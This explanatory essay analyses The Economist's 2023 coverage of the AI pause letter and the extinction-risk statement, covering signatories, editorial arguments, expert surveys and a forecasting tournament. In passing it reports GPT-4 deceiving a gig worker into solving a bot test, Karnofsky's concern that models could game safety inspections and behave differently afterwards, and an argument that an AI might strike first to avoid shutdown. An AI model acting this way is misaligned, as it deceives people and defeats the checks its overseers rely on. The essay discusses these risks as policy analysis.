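# How The Economist covered the 2023 AI pause letter and the extinction-risk statement

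## The two appeals of 2023 and who signed them

In the spring of 2023, two American non-profit groups published warnings about artificial intelligence and gathered signatures from well-known people. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The Economist, a British weekly, covered both appeals and opposed the pause in April.

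The sudden rise of large language models prompted both appeals. These are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, called GPT-4 the most powerful AI system ever released. The March letter came out two weeks after GPT-4.

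### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, is dated 22 March but became public on the 28th. Its central request was that AI labs immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training is the stage at which a company builds a model by running enormous quantities of data through it on specialised chips. Customers use the model only afterwards, so ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have stayed online during the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published three days later, explained that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or on products already on the market. The institute expected the request to affect only a very small number of companies.

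The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to include "all key actors". Most of the argument depended on the last condition. The institute believed that the labs would like to stop but felt pressure from competitors to keep going, and that a public promise by all of them would remove that pressure. If the labs could not do this quickly, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium".

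On the first morning, Kahn (2023) noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the institute had not defined how powerful "more powerful" was or explained how anyone would verify a pause. The institute soon suggested that the total amount of computation in a training run was a fair proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold. On verification, it offered little beyond a general call to track large pools of computing power. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who opposed the letter, told his Twitter followers that only governments could enforce such a moratorium, and that having them do so would be "awful innovation policy".

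The pause made the headlines, but it takes up only part of the text. During the six months, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers were to turn from building bigger models to making the existing ones more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. And developers were to work with policymakers on a system of governance containing, at a minimum:

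- new regulators dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and similar tools, to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical research on AI safety;
- institutions with the means to cope with economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy".

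None of these seven items requires a halt to training, so someone could reject the pause and still want the whole list. That matters for judging what The Economist did and didn't reject. The institute admitted that the list would take longer than six months to carry out, but hoped the pause would help build the political will. It also cited precedents. The letter's notes list human cloning and gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous) among the technologies that society has held back, and the FAQs add the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for work with recombinant DNA after halting some of their own experiments.

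The institute's staff drafted the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later fallen out with it; Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry. The heads of two smaller AI companies also signed, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture.

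Some signatories did not fully agree with the letter. Marcus thought it imperfect but right in spirit. Mostaque wrote, within days of signing, that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* includes both remarks. A signature is therefore stronger evidence of worry about the race between labs than of support for a six-month pause.

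Counts of the signatures vary widely. Perrigo found just over 1,000 at launch. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800, and Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported over 30,000. Both may be right, since the institute had stopped displaying new signatures while it checked each one, and the public list would have lagged far behind the number of people who had filled in the form. A copy of the letter from 5 May gives 27,565. By August 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* page showed 31,810.

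The institute had good reason to check the signatures. It had sent the letter out under embargo, but somebody shared it on social media too early, and pranksters added names before the planned publication. VICE listed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among the false signatories, along with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reports that Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told the outlet that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fakes and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then turned up on the list again, and so did Ja Rule's. By 31 March the institute was vouching for every name at the top of the list.

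Some of the researchers cited in the letter's footnotes were unhappy too. The first work cited is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote it, complained that the institute had misused it. The paper dealt with harms such as the concentration of power and damage to the information ecosystem, not with AI becoming too powerful.

### The extinction statement

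The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It does not specify who should mitigate the risk, how, or by when.

The statement was deliberately open-ended. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the particular dangers or remedies. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He similarly told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that people might object to small details in a longer text. He also wanted to show how many people in the field were already worried. Many had expressed their worries only in private, he said, and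 he called the statement a "coming-out" for some of the industry's leaders.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction-risk statement by the day it was published. The Center for AI Safety first showed it to a few prominent scientists, and through them it reached the big labs, where some employees added their names. No forgery scandal followed. Staff had confirmed every signatory by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

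Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind all these AI systems, headed the list of signatories to the extinction-risk statement. The chief executives of the three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, whose name had been forged on the March letter, did sign this statement. Signatories from well outside computing included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

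Reporters noticed that LeCun had not signed. He had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so his absence meant that the three men often called the godfathers of modern AI did not agree. He also led AI research at Meta, and the centre pointed out in its press release that no leader from the company had signed.

One signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection AI, had joined the board of The Economist's parent company in 2019, according to the paper's governance page. The World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman* profile still listed him on the board while he ran Inflection. The board manages the business, and the paper describes itself as editorially independent, so the tie is worth knowing about but gives little reason for suspicion.

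### Why the lists look so different

Six of the first fifty names on the extinction statement also appear among the roughly 110 prominent signatories that the institute listed under the pause letter in May 2023: Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both full lists are much longer, so the true overlap may be larger. Musk and Wozniak, whose signatures had drawn the headlines for the March letter, did not sign the extinction statement in May.

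The two appeals differ more sharply in where their signatories worked. Twelve of those fifty came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and most of the twelve were founders or senior executives. The pause letter had three prominent signatories from the same companies, all of them research scientists at DeepMind, and nobody at OpenAI signed it.

The obvious explanation is that the pause letter demanded nothing of signatories like Harari or Wozniak, whereas Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would have had to halt their own next models. Altman's stated objection was that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that the 22-word extinction statement had even less nuance, but suspected that it appealed to the lab chiefs because it didn't call for a pause. The Economist examined their motives that summer.

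How much each appeal demanded does not explain every decision to sign or not. Hinton still worked at Google in March and was avoiding criticism of any company; he resigned in May to speak freely. His absence from the first list is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of a pause.

The appeals also differ in the danger they describe. The pause letter warns of harms ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and the word "extinction" does not occur in its main text. The May statement leaves out the nearer harms. Critics had already accused the March signatories of drawing attention away from present problems, and the May statement was more open to that complaint. But it was also much harder to misread. Its signatories had endorsed a single claim, about extinction, and could not later say they had agreed only with its general spirit.

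### Four kinds of article in The Economist

The Economist's sections serve different purposes, but the paper prints nearly everything without a byline, so it is easy to mistake a report, or a remark quoted in one, for the paper's opinion. *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) found that The Economist still followed this practice in February 2026.

A leader is an unsigned editorial that states The Economist's own opinion. Journalists debate the leaders every week in meetings open to the whole editorial staff. *Method to the madness*, former employee Heubl's notes on a training session at the paper, includes the line "If pieces are stories, leaders are arguments". According to Heubl, a leader usually addresses the other side's best arguments and ends by recommending what somebody should do, which commits the paper to that view.

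News and science reports are also unsigned, but they mainly describe what happened and what other people think. The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023) reprints a report and a leader from the issue of 22 April. In the report, from the Science & technology section, named researchers explain how language models might misbehave, and the forecasts are not the paper's own. In the leader, "How to worry wisely about AI", the paper tells governments which rules to adopt. The Economist says that its stories mix news with analysis "incorporating The Economist's perspective", so a report can lean towards a view. But a report does not commit the paper to a policy, and the doubts of a forecaster it quotes should not be attributed to the paper.

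Schumpeter, the business column, has one author at a time. John Micklethwait introduced it when he was editor, according to the BBC's *New Bagehot columnist for the Economist*, and Adrian Wooldridge was its first writer. The column is unsigned, but its judgements are those of its current writer.

By Invitation is The Economist's section for guest essays, which their writers nearly always sign. In the newsletter *Vladimir Putin is losing his grip on Russia* (2026), the section's editor lists the president of Argentina, the prime minister of Spain and a founder of Iran's Revolutionary Guards among the year's contributors. The paper doesn't try to agree with all its contributors, whose opinions conflict.

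## April 2023: why The Economist rejected a pause

The Economist gave its verdict on the pause letter in its 22 April 2023 issue, almost four weeks after the letter became public. The leader, "How to worry wisely about AI", opens with three of the letter's questions: whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop non-human minds that might replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. It leaves out the question that came before those in the letter, about machines flooding our information channels with propaganda. It names only one signatory, Elon Musk, and none of the computer scientists who had helped with the text. Anyone who knew the letter only from the leader would have thought it more speculative, and more of a Musk project, than it was.

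The Economist took the fear seriously up to a point. It wrote that AI's capabilities already exceeded its creators' understanding, and that a system could do great harm without evil intent because its goals differed from its makers'. It didn't rule out a sudden shock to jobs, though it saw no sign of one and noted that new technology had so far created jobs to replace those it destroyed. It said the extinction scenarios "should not be dismissed", then rejected the pause in a single paragraph.

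### The reasons

In the order in which The Economist gave them, the reasons were:

1. The disaster scenarios all involve "a huge amount of guesswork" and a leap from today's technology.
2. Many of them imagine an AI with unlimited energy, money and computing power. These are real constraints today, and people could deny them to a rogue AI in future.
3. Experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field, compared with other forecasters.
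4. Musk was launching an AI company and had an interest in his rivals stopping work.
5. Heavy regulation, or a pause, therefore looked like an over-reaction for now.
6. Nobody could enforce a pause.

The points about guesswork, resources and expert bias all concern the size of the danger. The Economist's only objection to the pause itself was a single sentence: "A pause would also be unenforceable."

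The remark about Musk applies only to him. Reuters had called the campaign "Musk-backed", so his interest deserved a mention, but he had no part in writing the letter, and a signatory with a bad motive can still be right. Three weeks earlier, the Future of Life Institute had also argued in its FAQs, in answer to a question about rival countries, that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. If that was right, a new company would have gained little from the pause too.

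Calling something an "over-reaction" requires weighing the harm it would do against the risk it addresses. The Economist mentioned things AI might help with, such as new drugs, new materials and fusion power, but didn't estimate what would be lost in a six-month delay. It also treated the pause and "heavy regulation" together, although the pause was meant to be temporary and to affect only a few companies.

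### What The Economist wanted instead

The leader compared governments' approaches to regulating AI and did not argue for leaving the industry alone. Britain planned no new rules or regulator. America's approach was similar, though the Biden administration had begun asking the public what a rulebook might contain. The European Union's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk, with stricter monitoring and disclosure for self-driving cars than for music recommendations, and banned a few uses. China required companies to register AI products and pass a security review before release, perhaps more for political control than for safety.

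The Economist thought the light touch was unlikely to be enough and the EU was "closest to the mark". But it found the EU's classification of risks overwrought and preferred flexible rules based on principles. Under these rules, companies would have to disclose how they trained, ran and monitored their systems, and accept inspections. Governments could tighten the rules later.

The institute had already spelled out its own demands in Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for policymakers dated 12 April. Apart from the pause itself, the two programmes compare like this:

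| | Future of Life Institute | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Independent audits, and a certificate before release | Compulsory disclosure and inspections |
| Regulator | National AI agencies now | A dedicated regulator later, if needed |
| Computing power | Government monitoring; large amounts only after a risk assessment | No proposal |
| Liability | Makers of general-purpose AI pay for harm even without fault | No proposal |
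| Safety research | More public money | A research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| International rules | National agencies, eventually coordinated by an international body | Treaties like those on nuclear weapons, if plausible evidence of existential risk emerges |

The two programmes overlap heavily, and both start from the EU's draft law, which the institute suggested as the basis for its audits. Apart from the pause, they differ most on whether a company must get permission before it releases a powerful system. The Economist compared AI with cars, planes and medicines to show that it needed new rules, but regulators approve medicines before anyone may sell them. The leader mentions that some people wanted this for AI too, but never explains why inspections would be enough.

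The Economist said regulation was needed "for more mundane reasons than saving humanity", and listed bias, privacy and intellectual property. This list leaves out a kind of danger between the mundane and the apocalyptic. *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, a guest essay published on 28 April, argued that earlier fears had focused on machines that kill, enslave or replace people by physical means, whereas the new threat to civilisation came from AI's ability to manipulate and generate language. Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence* quotes Harari asking readers to imagine tools that mass-produce political content, fake news and "scriptures for new cults" during the 2024 American presidential race. This was close to the question that The Economist had cut from the letter. Denying resources to a rogue AI would not address this danger, because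 people would be running these systems on purpose.

### How good was the evidence on risk?

The Economist cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers to show that experts disagreed about existential risk. The median researcher put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. About 48% put it at 10% or more, and 25% put it at zero.

These numbers come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, an American research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two big machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that machines would at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".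 The Economist reported the 5% without the condition that such machines would exist, which made the researchers sound somewhat more worried than they were.

The survey had a 17% response rate, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the group tried to prevent this by usually paying respondents, $50 each in the final round, and by not mentioning AI risk in the invitation. These steps help but can't rule out the problem. The same post reports that the share of respondents who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, a change that can't be seen in a median.

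*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from the autumn of 2023, after both public appeals. It collected answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. The figures on extreme outcomes came from 559 people in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The median probability they gave was 5% both times, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. When asked specifically about extinction or permanent disempowerment, though, between 41% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

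Another result from that survey supports The Economist's position better than anything in the leader. Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Respondents did not have to consider enforcement or rivals who cheat, and most still did not choose slower progress, although 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many researchers evidently saw a real danger but did not think a slowdown was the answer. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, which both the letter and the leader proposed.

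The claim that experts overstate the risks in their own field rests on a forecasting study described in the same issue. Superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, gave an AI catastrophe about a tenth of the probability that AI experts did. The gap alone doesn't show which group was wrong. The Economist suggested that experts may have chosen their field because they thought it important. That seems plausible for people who study AI risk for a living, but less so for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, who mostly work on machine learning in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Their estimates may be uninformed, whether too high or too low.

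The charge of guesswork was fair, but low estimates are guesses too. The Future of Life Institute conceded in its FAQs that it might be wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, but said the implications were profound if it was right. It also gave examples that required little speculation. In 2022 researchers had shown that a model built to find medicines could design new biochemical weapons, and OpenAI's documentation described how GPT-4 could trick a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots.

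### Could anyone have enforced a pause?

The Economist's claim that nobody could enforce a pause is hard to reconcile with its claim that people could deny a rogue AI its resources. To cut off an AI's computing power, somebody has to know which machines it is running on and have authority over them. It was reasonable to hope for this in 2023, because training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months. But the same facts would help anyone enforcing a pause. A government that can keep chips from a rogue program can presumably also keep them from a company whose address it knows.

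The Future of Life Institute had argued in its April brief that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms, because governments can measure it and only a few suppliers make the advanced chips. It proposed that governments monitor data centres, that cloud companies check who their customers are, and that chips carry software to alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. The leader does not discuss any of these proposals.

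The brief also gives good reasons to doubt that a pause would work. Chinese companies had already got round American export controls by renting computing power from cloud providers. Because the controls covered only exports, the American government had limited means of spotting a large unauthorised training run at home. No government was going to build the missing monitoring and enforcement systems in time for an immediate pause. A voluntary pause would have depended on the labs keeping their promises to one another. The Economist was probably right about the pause that the letter asked for in the spring of 2023, but it gave no reason to think that every pause would fail.

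The Economist was open to nuclear-style treaties. On 18 April it published a guest essay, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, in which Marcus and Reuel (2023) called for the immediate creation of a neutral, non-profit agency for AI. It would advise on policy and develop tools for auditing chatbots and measuring misinformation. They cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as the best-known precedent. It has the right to inspect, and 81 countries unanimously approved its statute. They also described a softer model, the International Civil Aviation Organisation, whose members write their own laws but take advice from a global body. Gary Marcus had signed the pause letter, but the essay he wrote with Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, never mentions a pause.

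A treaty can be workable where an immediate pause is not. Countries approved the atomic agency's statute in 1956, eleven years after Hiroshima, when nobody doubted what the bombs could do. The pause letter allowed no time for negotiation, and there was no such agreement about the dangers of AI. The obstacles to a pause were therefore a lack of time and consent, rather than a technology that was impossible to police. Governments' consent depends on how dangerous they think AI is, so much of the objection about enforcement depends on the evidence of danger.

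The Future of Life Institute and The Economist put the burden of proof in opposite places. The institute wanted companies to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the risks would be manageable. The Economist wanted governments to hold back the strongest measures until "plausible evidence" of existential risk appeared. It didn't define plausible evidence, but it evidently didn't count a survey in which nearly half the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. Waiting works well for harms that show up early and can be repaired, such as biased hiring software, but badly if the first clear evidence is the catastrophe. The Economist's safeguard was the CERN-like body, which would monitor the risk, but it said only that governments "could" set one up.

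### The science report in the same issue

The report "How generative models could go wrong" makes the leader's preferred remedy look harder to carry out than the leader does. Sam Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, told The Economist that screening models before launch would get harder as they improved. Holden Karnofsky, a former OpenAI board member who advised a group that had tested GPT-4, thought models might learn to game the tests, as people under supervision learn to spot attempts to trick them. A model could then behave well during an inspection but not afterwards. Compulsory disclosure has a similar weakness. Companies can describe their data and procedures, but the report explains that nobody understands in detail how the models produce their answers, and that the methods for finding out become exponentially harder as models grow.

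Falling costs could make it harder to deny resources to dangerous systems. Academics had built Alpaca from one of Meta's models for less than $600, and it matched an older version of ChatGPT on some tasks. Bad actors could likewise retrain an openly available model to be unsafe.

The most extreme scenarios seem to need an AI that makes itself cleverer. Karnofsky thought this plausible if AI could automate research, including research on its own algorithms. The economist Matt Clancy doubted it, and argued that only full automation would be enough. In *What if we could automate invention?*, he explains why with a simplified version of a model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. Technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as much labour from inventors as the last. If humans do all the inventing and their number doubles every century, each step takes a century. If robots do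 all of it instead, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, there is ten times the labour for twice the work. Each step then takes a fifth as long as the one before: a hundred years, then twenty, then four, then less than one.

Partial automation has a very different effect. Suppose robots take over 2.3% of the remaining human tasks every year, so that after a century humans do only a tenth of what they did at the start. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. The workforce on each of those tasks grows by 3% a year, 2.3% from displaced workers and 0.7% from population growth, and doubles in about 23 years. Each step therefore takes about 23 years, which is more than four times as fast as before, but the pace never increases because no step is complete until the humans have finished their part. This holds whether the robots do 1% of the tasks or 99%.

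Clancy acknowledges that his most important assumption is that every task is essential. If robots could make up for scarce human experiments with much more data analysis, growth would accelerate even without full automation. He thinks human work is probably a real bottleneck for a large share of the tasks. But his model covers all of invention, including laboratory work and entrepreneurship, while Karnofsky's loop requires only AI research, which could be fully automated much sooner because much of it happens on computers. An AI could also help someone make a virus without setting off runaway growth.

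Researchers were split. In the AI Impacts survey, 54% gave the argument for an explosion of progress about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. The survey's version of the argument has AI doing "nearly all" research and development, which Clancy argues is not enough to cause such an explosion.

The Economist also included the doubts about expert forecasts in the report, and wrote that few researchers thought a threatening superintelligence was close. But the report ends more anxiously than the leader, which had asked governments for "a measured approach". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had spoken of a "civilisational moment" for AI, wanted far more resources for research on alignment and governance. The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research "much more" priority had risen from 14% in 2016 to 33%. The report closes with Norbert Wiener, the mathematician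 who founded cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people might react to their machines too late, like a driver who brakes after the car has hit the wall. The Economist added that his view was "increasingly shared".

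## May to July 2023: the extinction statement, the bosses' motives and the forecasters' doubts

*Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023), a Schumpeter column in The Economist's issue of 27 May 2023, discussed the motives of the AI bosses three days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The column is easy to mistake for a reply to the statement because several of the best-known signatories came from the companies it discusses.

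### The bosses' motives

The columnist had visited Anthropic in San Francisco. Jack Clark, a co-founder, compared the need to control harmful AI with the Baruch Plan, a failed attempt in 1946 to put atomic weapons under UN control. Sam Altman had told Congress that month that regulation was critical. Other founders said they were already telling officials in Washington privately about problems they had found in their own chatbots, including racist output and help with making bombs. Silicon Valley had traditionally preferred to ask forgiveness rather than permission, and the columnist saw a commercial reason for the change.

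Rules cost money to follow, and big established firms can most easily afford them. Microsoft and Google could, and so could OpenAI and Anthropic, which they had funded and which had trained models on big tech's cloud platforms. Open-source developers, who build on models that anyone can download and alter, had much less money. They had become serious competitors since March, when Meta's model LLaMA leaked online. People in Silicon Valley were saying that open-source models could nearly match the commercial ones at hundredths of the cost. Clark called open-source AI a "very troubling concept", since it is hard to control in the hands of a hostile state or a teenager writing ransomware. A rule against such models might stop the teenager, but it would also remove a cheap competitor to Anthropic.

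The columnist worried about the loss of competition. Google has a search business to protect and Microsoft sells software to companies, so both would probably use AI to improve their existing products rather than replace them. The technology might then bring about less change than it could.

The headline is harsher than the column. The Economist added a line under it saying that the giants "want to hold back open-source competitors". The columnist wrote only that regulation would benefit them, accepted that the risks might fully justify their requests, and concluded that the desires for safety and for profit "may be aligned". The columnist was describing incentives and gave no evidence of what any executive intended.

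The same reasoning applies to The Economist's own proposals. Its April leader had asked for compulsory disclosure and inspections, which would presumably burden a small developer more than Google. The columnist didn't have to defend the leader, but a reader of both would have wanted to know how the paper proposed to spare small firms.

The columnist had found some of the field's pioneers less worried about machines outthinking humans than about the dangers of their current products. That observation was out of date within days, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about extinction risk.

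### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning is worth as evidence, but doesn't make the danger any smaller. If Altman would have called AI dangerous whether or not he believed it, people learn nothing from hearing him say so and have to look for evidence elsewhere. The column is a good reason to examine the rules that companies ask for and find out who would pay for them. But the extinction statement asked for no rules, and the column is a poor reason to dismiss the risk.

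The argument also doesn't apply to many of the signatories. University researchers had no chatbot to shield from open-source rivals, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google by the time he signed. Academics can have other motives for warning of danger, such as attention or research money, but some of their motives would lead them to play it down. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, mentioned how hard it was for researchers like himself to accept that work they had thought beneficial might do severe harm.

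Yoshua Bengio shared some of the columnist's worry, warning that licences and limits on open-source models could leave a few labs with dangerous amounts of power. So one can believe both that the risk is real and that the companies would profit from the remedy.

Anyone who discounts Altman's warning because of his job should also discount Yann LeCun's reassurance. LeCun, who publicly rejected both appeals, worked for Meta, whose leaked model had set off the open-source boom.

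### The forecasting tournament

On 10 July The Economist published *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, a Science & technology article that quoted the extinction statement and discussed a forecasting study. It begins with the physicist Enrico Fermi, who, before the first nuclear test in 1945, offered his colleagues a bet on whether the blast would set fire to the atmosphere. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, had already calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't. Nobody can do a similar calculation for AI, so people ask forecasters instead.

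The study was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on the risks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are probably reversed.

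Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons as they worked in teams. A "catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity died within five years, and "extinction" that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median probabilities for AI as the cause:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
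| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' column rests on only about 30 people.

In April The Economist had put the experts' figure for extinction at 3.9%, not 3%. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, so the experts could not have changed their answers after that. The institute published its results only in the summer, so the difference most likely came from a change in the analysis, such as who counted as an AI expert. There were so few experts that reclassifying a handful could shift the median that much.

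The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the best forecasters, so for every date after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict each other's answers and earn more the closer they get. People who did well at this gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, just five people, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community and have often discussed forecasts together, so a high score may reflect how well they know each other more than how well they predict events.

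### Why the two groups disagreed

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises the July article. According to this summary, superforecasters accepted that AI could make other dangers worse but were less sure about the dangers specific to AI. Superforecasters and experts also differed on how society would respond.

In the tournament's written arguments, doubters stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of reaching them. Those who were more worried answered that an AI might only need to succeed once, perhaps with a biological weapon, and might attack first to prevent people from shutting it down. The point about remote places is a decent argument against extinction, but a weak one against a catastrophe that kills one person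 in ten.

Part of the gap came from different expectations about how soon very capable AI would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters saw only a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour entirely) would arrive by 2070. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked people to assume that it would. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.) The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times after it, so timing explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

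The choice of experts probably mattered too. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers may not be typical of their field.

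The tournament gives some support to the April leader's claim about expert bias, but people who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from nuclear war and pandemics as high. That looks more like a general belief that the world is fragile than attachment to one's own subject.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates with mostly anonymous usernames, and by then had forgotten the original question.

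A later study gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes bringing together 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, and the two sides barely moved closer, although Karger thought they had understood each other's arguments well. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might resolve the disagreement. The best single question would have narrowed the 25-point gap by about one point.

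The two groups' long-run forecasts were surprisingly similar. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the worried group saw a 40% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong. Sceptics who expect the harm to come later have less reason to hurry, but not much reason to oppose safety research.

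### Even the low estimate is high

The Economist's subheading called superforecasters "more optimistic", which is true but slightly misleading. Their 0.38% estimate, taken at face value and multiplied by a world population of eight billion, gives about 30 million expected deaths. This is a rough calculation, not a finding of the tournament, and it leaves out everyone who would never be born.

The statement had ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% for nuclear war and about 0.012% for natural and engineered pathogens combined. They considered AI five times as likely as nuclear war to wipe out humanity, and about 30 times as likely as disease. They rated nuclear war the greatest risk only for catastrophes, at 4% compared with 2.13% for AI.

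The superforecasters and the experts also both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters put nuclear war ahead in one case, when they were asked after the tournament to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing yet on these dangers. So people can doubt the experts' numbers and still agree with the statement.

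These small probabilities are unreliable, though. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or firmer views. But nobody had tested that, and Karger says researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. The 30 million could be far too high or far too low. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than any single number, because the same people answered about all of them in the same format.

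### Bengio's case for acting early

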